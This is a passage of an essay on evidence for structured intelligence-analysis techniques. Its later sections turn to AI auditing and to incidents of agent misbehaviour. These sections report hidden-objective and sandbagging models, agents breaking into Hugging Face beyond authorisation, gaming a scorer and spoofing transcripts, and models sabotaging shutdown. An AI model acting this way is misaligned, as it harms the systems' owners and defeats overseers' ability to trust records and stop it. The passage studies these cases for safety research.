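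In the second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets received ACH-style matrices. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only consistent evidence, and 15% counted only inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately, compared with 33% of those who counted only inconsistent evidence, a group of only nine people.

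Dhami and colleagues conclude that analysts show less confirmation bias than advocates of ACH assume. But the analysts in their study had no earlier judgment to defend, and they could see from the labels which evidence counted against each hypothesis. An analyst who has spent years predicting that a government will survive has a stronger reason to dismiss contrary evidence.

In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel identified seven articles describing six experiments and concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit. Mandel co-wrote several of those articles, so the review is not fully independent. However, the MITRE, Whitesmith and law-student experiments did not involve him and also gave ACH little support. A reader on the annotation website Hypothesis suggested that Heuer's ideas may already have reduced confirmation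 bias in intelligence agencies, leaving less for ACH to correct. This could explain the result for MITRE's experienced analysts, but not for the law students.

### Messy problems, audit trails and teamwork

Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. Mandel's and Dhami's teams both reply that they see no reason for ACH to help with harder problems if it does not help with an easy one. This reply is not entirely convincing, because Heuer designed the matrix to relieve the strain on memory, and a problem that fits on a page or two causes little strain.

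Karvetski and Mandel tested the objection with less precise evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with reliability grades like those in NATO reports. ACH users followed Bayes' rule no more closely than people without the technique. Evidence that ACH users had rated as no better than a coin toss, which should have had no effect, still had about 30% as much effect on their matrices as evidence they considered certain.

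These cases were uncertain but short, with only three pieces of evidence each. The Iowa problem had 60, and ACH still did not reduce the experienced analysts' bias. Neither experiment had a known right answer. A better test would use a large, unreliable collection of reports about a case whose true explanation the researchers knew. Nobody has run such a test, so the claim that ACH improves accuracy on messy problems could be true but is unsupported.

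Heuer also valued the matrix as an audit trail, a record of how an analyst reached a conclusion. In the British trial, Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 ACH users gave a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose work they could check gave conclusions consistent with that work. A reviewer could still find it useful to spot a mismatch and ask about it, but one who assumed that the matrix explained the conclusion would have been wrong in those nine cases.

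Another claim, that a matrix helps colleagues see exactly where they disagree, is plausible but has little evidence behind it. In a 2008 study by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, which was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study cannot show whether the technique made teamwork better or worse.

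The scores can even create disagreement. In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5, but they differ in how readily they score a piece of evidence −2. The first uses −2 readily and gives B −6, the second uses it for two of the three pieces and gives B −5, and the third saves it for extreme cases and gives B −3. The first analyst therefore ranks A higher, the second ranks the two equal and the third ranks B higher. They would discover that they agree if they discussed the evidence, but not if they compared only their totals.

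### Combining judgments afterwards

Mandel and colleagues got better results by correcting the British analysts' answers afterward. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, so the researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that did. If someone gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the correction takes five points from each. The correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total cut of 61%. Averaging as few as three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

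Part of this improvement would occur without any expertise, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. It reduced the error in randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by about 13 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after the correction. The 50 analysts' combined answer was more accurate than that. Averaging also brought their ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it did not do for the random answers, so the analysts did have some knowledge to combine.

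Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that took people through Bayes' rule one part at a time. Neither method improved accuracy, but correcting and combining people's answers afterwards improved it greatly. Training may still help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that brief instruction made 43 analysts' probabilities more consistent with each other and with Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately afterwards, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasted.

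A simple average of analysts' probabilities may be enough. Giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more consistent did not help in the British trial, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting sometimes reduces accuracy. American agencies have also tried a classified prediction market, which combines analysts' forecasts and shows them the result. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) recommends some scepticism about that comparison, but he thinks agencies should look closely at such methods.

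To average judgments, agencies would need analysts to give numbers, but most agencies now prefer words such as "likely". The analysts would also have to judge the same list of hypotheses, and averaging cannot repair an incomplete list. If the British problem had omitted the Conda, the corrected average would have given a combined 100% to three tribes whose correct probabilities add up to 54%.

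## Do the techniques improve intelligence work in practice?

In experiments on these techniques, participants usually get a prepared problem and a short time to solve it. Working analysts choose their own methods, write to deadlines and often never find out whether they were right, so evidence from inside the agencies is scarce and hard to interpret.

### How many analysts use them

For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and held follow-up interviews with 15. One in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had training in them or thought them valuable. Time pressure had no statistically significant relation to use.

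Coulthart found a Cramér's V of 0.41 between training and use of the techniques, and 0.23 between perceived value and use, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). As a simplified example, if half the analysts had training, a V of 0.41 would mean that about 86% of the trained analysts and 47% of the others used the techniques. If half the analysts thought the techniques valuable, a V of 0.23 would mean that about 78% of that half and 56% of the others used them.

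These figures do not show that more training would produce more users. Analysts who already liked the techniques may have sought out the courses, and some may value the techniques because they have used them.

The result for time pressure is surprising. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods in 2014, almost all said that many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Both findings could be right. Nearly everyone at Coulthart's agency may have been rushed, which would leave little difference to compare, and a survey of 80 people could easily miss a modest effect. Analysts may also say they have no time for a method when they mean that it isn't worth the time. Advocates reply that using a technique early in a project saves time later, when colleagues edit the paper and agree on its wording.

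### What 63 finished papers contained

Artner and colleagues also read a sample of 63 papers that the agencies had sent to policymakers. The sample consisted of 29 long assessments that the CIA posted during two weeks of July 2014, 14 papers from the same month by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint judgments for all the agencies, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues. The researchers found signs of a technique in 18 papers (29%). The table counts each of the 18 under its main technique.

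| Technique | CIA assessments (29) | Council papers (14) | Other papers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative scenarios | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Indicators | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key assumptions check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Team A/Team B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "What if?" analysis | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brainstorming | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison with historical cases | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any technique | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Two of the four Council papers mentioned a technique only in a box or an appendix. None of the 18 presented an ACH matrix or a devil's advocate's case. Analysts might have used such methods without saying so, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, since almost all included a note on how the research was done.

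The papers that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes. For example, the paper built on an assumptions check gave the evidence for and against four beliefs behind a widely shared judgment, and discussed what would follow if each belief were wrong. Most papers that did not use a technique predicted a single outcome and assumed that current trends would continue. Many Council papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses.

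The reviewers also checked the papers against the official tradecraft standards. Papers that used a technique were clearly better at including alternatives and somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at arguing logically. The two groups differed little on the other standards. Few papers in either group consistently described how reliable their sources were.

### Why the comparison cannot show cause

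Part of the advantage comes from how the reviewers sorted the papers. A paper built around alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome, so it will score well on the number of outcomes covered. The sorting was also uncertain. Most of the scenario papers in the third group did not explain how their scenarios were developed, so Artner and colleagues could not tell whether a structured method or an expert's intuition had produced them. Yet they counted a Council paper with unexplained scenarios among those that used no technique.

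The choice of projects could account for much of the rest. Analysts may use techniques mainly on broad, long-range questions, where any competent author would discuss several outcomes. Suppose an agency writes 50 papers on such questions, 20 of them using a technique, and 50 routine papers, five of them using a technique. Suppose also that the techniques have no effect, so that 80% of the broad papers and 20% of the routine ones discuss several outcomes whether or not they use a technique. Then 68% of the papers that use a technique would discuss several outcomes, compared with 44% of the others.

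When they judged the papers, the reviewers also knew which ones had used a technique, and they did not check whether any had been right. They acknowledged these limits and described the project as a pilot for a larger study. Artner said in 2022 that the agencies had not funded the larger study.

A more basic limitation for hypothesis generation is that every paper in the sample that used a technique dealt mainly with what might happen in the future. None used a technique to answer a factual question about the past or present, such as why a country had stopped testing missiles. The pilot therefore offers some evidence that techniques accompany broader forecasts, but none about whether they help analysts explain what an adversary is already doing.

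Artner and colleagues suggest a way to fill this gap. Reviewers could choose a question that the agencies could answer only later, such as the properties of a secret weapon that its owner eventually used in battle. They could then check whether a technique had helped analysts find the right answer when that answer went against the conventional view.

### A favourable review and an objection

Coulthart also reviewed published research on 12 of the techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. He concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis.

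The second conclusion is somewhat at odds with his support for ACH, because ACH differs from other ways of comparing explanations mainly in favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If weighing the evidence matters more, analysts might keep the matrix and drop the scoring rule. His support for brainstorming also needs qualifying, since he found that working face to face reduces creativity.

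Coulthart then ran an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence and says it confirmed the findings on face-to-face work and on weighing evidence. If he divided them into two groups, each had only about ten people, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference. The older brainstorming experiments are much stronger evidence for the finding on face-to-face work.

In a 2017 article on the same 12 techniques, Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the studies of ACH were small, some had no control group or an unsuitable one, and almost none measured whether people's judgments were accurate. The results were also mixed, since ACH reduced confirmation bias only among the novices in MITRE's experiment.

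Several of the larger trials appeared after Coulthart's article, and these mostly found that ACH made little difference. But even the evidence available in 2017 did not justify the label "highly credible".

### Overcorrection and inconsistency

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that the designers of structured techniques treat each bias as an error in one direction, when most biases have an opposite. Analysts can be underconfident as well as overconfident, and a technique that corrects one error can cause the other.

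An agency needs to know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it can tell whether a technique that makes them more cautious would help. If events to which they give a 70% chance happen 55% of the time, lowering the estimate to 60% reduces the error from 15 points to 5. But if those events happen 85% of the time, the same change increases the error from 15 points to 25.

The second case may fit some agencies better. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Making the forecasts more extreme afterwards removed much of the error. For such analysts, the loss of confidence from a premortem could be harmful.

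The argument is weaker against techniques for generating hypotheses. In the Oklahoma experiments, people usually thought their lists were more complete than they were, so a technique that made them doubt those lists would shift their confidence in the right direction. It could still overcorrect, for instance if analysts spent weeks on remote possibilities or gave a threat too much weight because they had described it in detail.

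The other main criticism is about random inconsistency, which psychologists call noise. Two analysts may judge the same evidence differently, and one analyst may judge it differently on different days. Chang and his co-authors argue that the techniques do nothing to reduce noise and may increase it, because analysts can interpret each step differently.

Suppose analysts' probabilities are 10 points too high on average and also scatter around that average by about 10 points. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a typical total error of about 14 points. A technique might halve the bias to 5 points but raise the scatter to 15, because analysts follow its steps in different ways. The total error would then rise to about 16 points, although an agency that measured only the bias would think the technique had worked.

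Inconsistency between analysts is harmful when they judge probabilities, but it can help when they generate explanations. If four analysts give four different probabilities for a fuel shortage, at least three are wrong. Combining four different lists of explanations, however, makes it more likely that the true one is included. An agency could therefore encourage analysts to work differently while they generate hypotheses, then average their probabilities once they have agreed on a list.

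### The practitioners' reply

Many people who have worked in intelligence think that critics apply the wrong test. In a recent article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Kristian Gustafson of Brunel University argues that the techniques are "thinking tools" whose main value is to make reasoning clear and defensible, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A military commander who can see the assumptions behind an assessment and the alternatives the analysts considered can decide how far to rely on it. An expert's unexplained opinion may be just as convincing but is much harder to check.

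Gustafson also argues that a written record lets an organisation learn from its mistakes. This seems right, but a record helps only if it shows how the analyst actually reached the conclusion, and the matrices in the British trial did not always show this.

He also says that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, but this is a claim about accuracy and needs the kind of evidence he says critics overvalue. He suggests that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. He also suggests that rigorous use of the techniques may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German analysts did not. But the agencies also had different intelligence and read Russia's intentions differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the techniques.

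Gustafson studied national intelligence papers with the British government in 2025. He reports that combining structured reasoning with standard wording for probabilities made the papers more reliable and useful. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the wording.

Another defence is that the techniques are meant to improve teamwork and document reasoning as well as reduce bias, as the National Research Council notes. Artner and colleagues add that most experiments have tested people working alone, although the designers meant the techniques for groups. This is a fair criticism of many of the ACH trials, but it is a weaker defence of brainstorming and devil's advocacy, which psychologists have tested on groups many times.

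Some former practitioners put more weight on insight, meaning a new understanding that the reports alone do not supply. They often find the techniques useful but doubt that a procedure can replace expertise and intuition. Of the benefits practitioners mention, insight is the closest to hypothesis generation. Researchers could test it by asking analysts to list their explanations before and after using a technique, then waiting to see which was true.

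Heuer was doubtful about such tests. In a 2010 email to other teachers of intelligence, he suggested that common sense might be enough to show that starting with several hypotheses is better than starting with one. He was also inclined to ignore any experiment that did not exactly reproduce how agencies use ACH. Common sense supports starting with several hypotheses, but it is not enough to determine how many useful ones a technique adds or whether they are worth the time.

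### What IARPA's CREATE programme found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) made the largest attempt to test improved versions of the techniques. Its programme, *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*, paid teams at four universities (George Mason, Monash, Melbourne and Syracuse) to build software that would help groups reason together. According to IARPA, the programme was planned to run for four and a half years from September 2016 but ended in February 2020, about a year early.

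IARPA hired independent testers to compare all four systems with ordinary working methods. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Individuals vs. BARD* that the testers relied on volunteers who received little pay. So many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the testers stopped early without statistically useful data. The remaining results come from the teams that built the systems.

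Korb and his colleagues at Monash built BARD, in which a group draws a diagram of causes and effects and attaches probabilities to it, and the software does the calculations. Members contribute anonymously, and a facilitator guides the discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 256 people to 25 teams using BARD or to a control group of 58 individuals using Google's office software. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks.

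One problem tested a pattern called explaining away. Suppose only rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. There is a 40% chance that it rained and, independently, a 30% chance that the sprinkler was on. Seeing that the lawn is wet raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 52%. Learning that it rained should bring that probability back to 30%, since the rain fully accounts for the wet grass, but people often fail to adjust it correctly.

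The BARD teams did better on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the control group's scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, the average BARD team would have beaten at least 92% of the individuals. This is a much larger benefit than any ACH trial has found. But Korb and colleagues compared teams of six to nine people with individuals, so some of the benefit may have come from having more people, and the trial does not show how much came from the technique itself. They chose this comparison because American analysts usually work alone, and for the same reason it is useful to an agency deciding whether to buy the software.

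The Melbourne team tested its system, SWARM, on professional analysts. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports that groups of analysts using SWARM wrote much better-reasoned reports than the same analysts did with their usual methods, a difference of 1.37 standard deviations. The team's own account, Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, claims gains of this size only "in the right conditions". IARPA kept only the Melbourne team for the second phase.

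SWARM looks promising for generating hypotheses because members first write separate analyses, as in a nominal group. They then comment on and rate each other's work, and the highest-rated analysis becomes the basis of the team's report. Choosing the analysis this way could discard an unpopular but correct explanation, as voting on sticky notes can.

The Syracuse team compared people using a flexible program, people using a technique with steps in a set order, and people using no technique. Those using the flexible program reasoned best. This suggests that the fixed order of steps in traditional techniques may cause some of their problems, although the participants were members of the public working online.

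The Melbourne and Syracuse teams scored the quality of people's reasoning, not whether their conclusions were right. A report can set out its evidence clearly, consider two alternatives and still omit the true explanation. Reviewers also disagree about quality. *Better Together*, a study that used 64 reports from the Melbourne project, concludes that people can apply the American tradecraft standards reliably only if several of them rate each report and combine their scores. If an agency has a single reviewer grade each paper, the scores may therefore depend as much on the reviewer as on the technique.

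IARPA's one example of the programme's practical value is from April 2020, when about 100 Australian researchers used SWARM to write a report on ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions and delivered it to the health minister after three weeks. The example shows that a large group can use the system to produce a report quickly, but not that the report was better than one the group would have written without it.

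### What a field trial would need

Researchers have recently done more to propose new methods than to evaluate existing ones inside agencies. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend combining structured techniques with forecasting methods, such as precisely worded questions and numerical probabilities. This would make evaluation easier, because an agency can later check a numerical forecast against what happened. To evaluate hypothesis generation as well, the agency would have to save each team's list of explanations before anyone shortened it.

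The agency would then need to choose at random which projects used a technique, so that harder questions did not end up mostly in one group. It would also need many more papers than RAND reviewed. If a technique raised the chance of listing the true explanation from 50% to 60%, a trial would need nearly 400 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single office could take years to write that many, and the trial could use only questions whose answers eventually became known.

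## How have investigators worked out what an AI system was after?

An intelligence agency may wait years to learn which explanation was true. AI researchers can avoid the wait by running an auditing game, in which they train a model to pursue a chosen objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known investigation of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents claiming that reward models make certain errors, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to do whatever it had read would score highly, whether or not users would want it. The researchers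 also trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model's behaviour and tried to explain it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three could examine the network's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams used unusual prompts, patterns inside the network and the training data.

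Access to the training data may have made this easier than a real audit. The invented documents described the scoring errors plainly, so a team that came across them could read much of the right hypothesis instead of thinking of it. A developer whose model had picked up an objective by accident would probably have no such documents. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models trained to deliberately underperform, and the auditors could not identify them from their answers alone.

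### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, and had them audit the model from the first game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses. Some of these behaviours amount to objectives, such as making users emotionally attached, while others are only habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

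The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them described the true behaviour. This is close to the Oklahoma group's measure, the chance that a list contains the right answer. The experiment therefore tests hypothesis generation more directly than most research on intelligence techniques does. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded with some of the tools, over 16 attempts at each model.

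| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Attempts in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model altered to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A varied batch of answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| A varied batch of messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
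| A varied batch of plain texts that the model had continued | 58.0% |

The last three tools helped because another model wrote a wide range of inputs for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own inputs, the tools did no better than ordinary conversation. The auditor often didn't use them, or tried inputs that were unlikely to reveal anything new.

Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. But when the tool made a model write messages as a user, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then posed as staff from several companies and saw that only Anthropic staff got special treatment, which ruled out general flattery. With this tool,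 it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

In other cases the auditor had good evidence and still missed the explanation. Petri's reports on the peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the auditor mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis and hard to come up with the right one.

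Petri's reports also narrowed the auditor's search. Auditors that read them questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Auditors with the reports recognised excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them) but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, compared with 60). Someone else's suggestion steered people in the "area X" experiment in much the same way.

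The 58% does not predict how real audits would go. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles one that has acquired an objective by accident. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do much better.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

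In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had planted an objective this time, so investigators had no known answer to check their conclusions against.

The early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This was a reasonable guess because Hugging Face held records of other AI systems' attempts at similar tasks. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

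METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Each task told an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. For many of the programs this was impossible. Within hours, though, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, about two days before most of them joined the attack.

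The agents kept going because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case seeing it disqualified them. That warning is hard to explain if the agents were after the answers.

The agents wrongly expected the scorer to apply the check because they relied on the research paper that introduced the test. OpenAI had not included the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would have seen little reason for the attack. The analysts who misjudged Khrushchev in 1962 faced the same difficulty, because they did not know what he expected. The METR and Redwood investigators, however, could read the agents' expectation in their messages.

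Some invented figures show which evidence matters most. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the agents were equally likely to have wanted to understand the scorer or to have wanted only answers. Agents would search for records of earlier attempts in either case, because the records might contain both solutions and clues about scoring, so the search doesn't change the investigator's estimate. But suppose agents would have an 80% chance of carrying on for days after getting the flag if they wanted to understand the scorer, and a 10% chance if they wanted only answers. Seeing them carry on then raises the probability that they wanted to understand the scorer from 50% to 89%.

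The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour with the most new recruits. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
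| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined the attack mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or records. The early account therefore described a common motive, but probably not the most common one. METR notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about scoring. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and seem to have joined hoping to find something useful.

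The agents' transcripts are strong evidence against a more innocent explanation, that the agents thought the attack was part of the task. The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was allowed. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and one noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target program's server. It is less clear whether agents treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to cooperate with one another in some situations, but the investigation did not cover how training had shaped their behaviour.

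### Altered transcripts and an AI analyst

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such false entries. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

The tampering is evidence about the agents' motive. An agent would have a reason to falsify the record of how it got the flag if it expected the scorer to read its transcript, but not if it needed only the flag. The investigators found much less sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

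All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A skilful forgery would be harder to spot, and METR says it cannot rule out having missed some. But the conclusions about motive are based mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which the agents showed little interest in changing.

The reliance on an AI analyst is a more serious weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol's analysis often took the agents' point of view. For example, when one agent sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

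The investigators did not catch the model lying, but METR admits that the model may have lied or deliberately misled them without their noticing. The model produced the counts in the table above, and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the gap between 97 and 89 means very little. The stronger evidence is that the agents kept working to disguise how they had got the flags when they already had them, which the report supports with many of the agents' own messages. People could have checked the counts by labelling a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels.

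The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. So they could not try the most informative experiment, which was to tell new agents that their score did not depend on how they obtained the flag and see whether they still looked for ways to fool the scorer.

### METR's call for routine inquiries

In July 2026, shortly before the investigation began, METR had asked for more than this. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 such incidents at major developers by May. Under METR's proposal, investigators would try to establish what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced them. Independent researchers would lead each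 inquiry or at least review it thoroughly.

METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full inquiry might take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI got transcripts and interviews, but OpenAI limited the dates and questions they could cover. It could also remove confidential information from their report.

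The extra access matters because researchers can find a possible motive in transcripts, but they usually have to change an agent's situation to test whether that motive explains its behavior. METR's proposal mainly covers this kind of testing. It gives little guidance on how investigators should come up with motives that don't appear in the transcripts.

### Chimpanzees and missing explanations

Investigators can also go wrong by never considering a dull explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

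Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace proposed that the apes had simply learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted, a possibility most of his colleagues had not tried to rule out.

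Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in work on AI. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to cheat, although the model might just have played badly. They accept the study's main finding, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, but object that researchers often describe a model as deceiving or pretending before testing a simpler explanation.

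They also warn against reading a model's written reasoning as a literal record of its thoughts, because it may reflect only part of what produces the behaviour. The warning also applies to the Hugging Face investigation. It matters less when a model's actions match what it wrote, as when agents wrote about fooling a scorer and then spent days building tools to do it.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the seriousness of a risk should not change how people judge the evidence for it. Some researchers might object that scheming could do so much harm that any sign of it should count. The paper's position seems right about what to believe, but a developer could still reasonably take precautions against scheming even if it thinks scheming is an unlikely explanation.

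### Survival or unclear instructions?

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which many people took as a sign that the models wanted to survive. In July 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested this alarming explanation against a more mundane one.

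Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found another explanation in the written reasoning of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version of the test, the model sometimes resisted a shutdown even though its instructions warned it to accept one, and each time it wrote that it had to finish the maths or save its progress. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown without saying which mattered more. The team then changed the instructions to see whether the resistance would stop.

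| What the instructions said | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. The 7% overstates the resistance, because the team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 attempts each.

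The last two rows are the most diagnostic. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist most when it is about to be wiped, and should still resist after finishing the maths. If unclear instructions were the cause, the model should not resist in either case, and the team found no resistance in either. A weak or rare drive could still exist. If a model resisted in 0.3% of attempts, a set of 1,000 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance.

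The models may also have recognised the situation as a test. When there was no warning, a third of Gemini's failures to comply included written doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. With a warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included such doubts. A model that doesn't take the threat seriously has no reason to resist being wiped, so the fourth row is weaker evidence than it first appears.

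Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't end it, even when they said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete their task. How often they did so depended on how clear and strong the instruction was and where it appeared.

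A reader of the DeepMind study proposed an explanation that the team had not distinguished from its own. The model may resist shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task, and comply only when an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. The model would then have no wish to survive for its own sake, but might resist shutdown in many other situations where nobody had told it not to. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a model that reasons this way about its current task, and are not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

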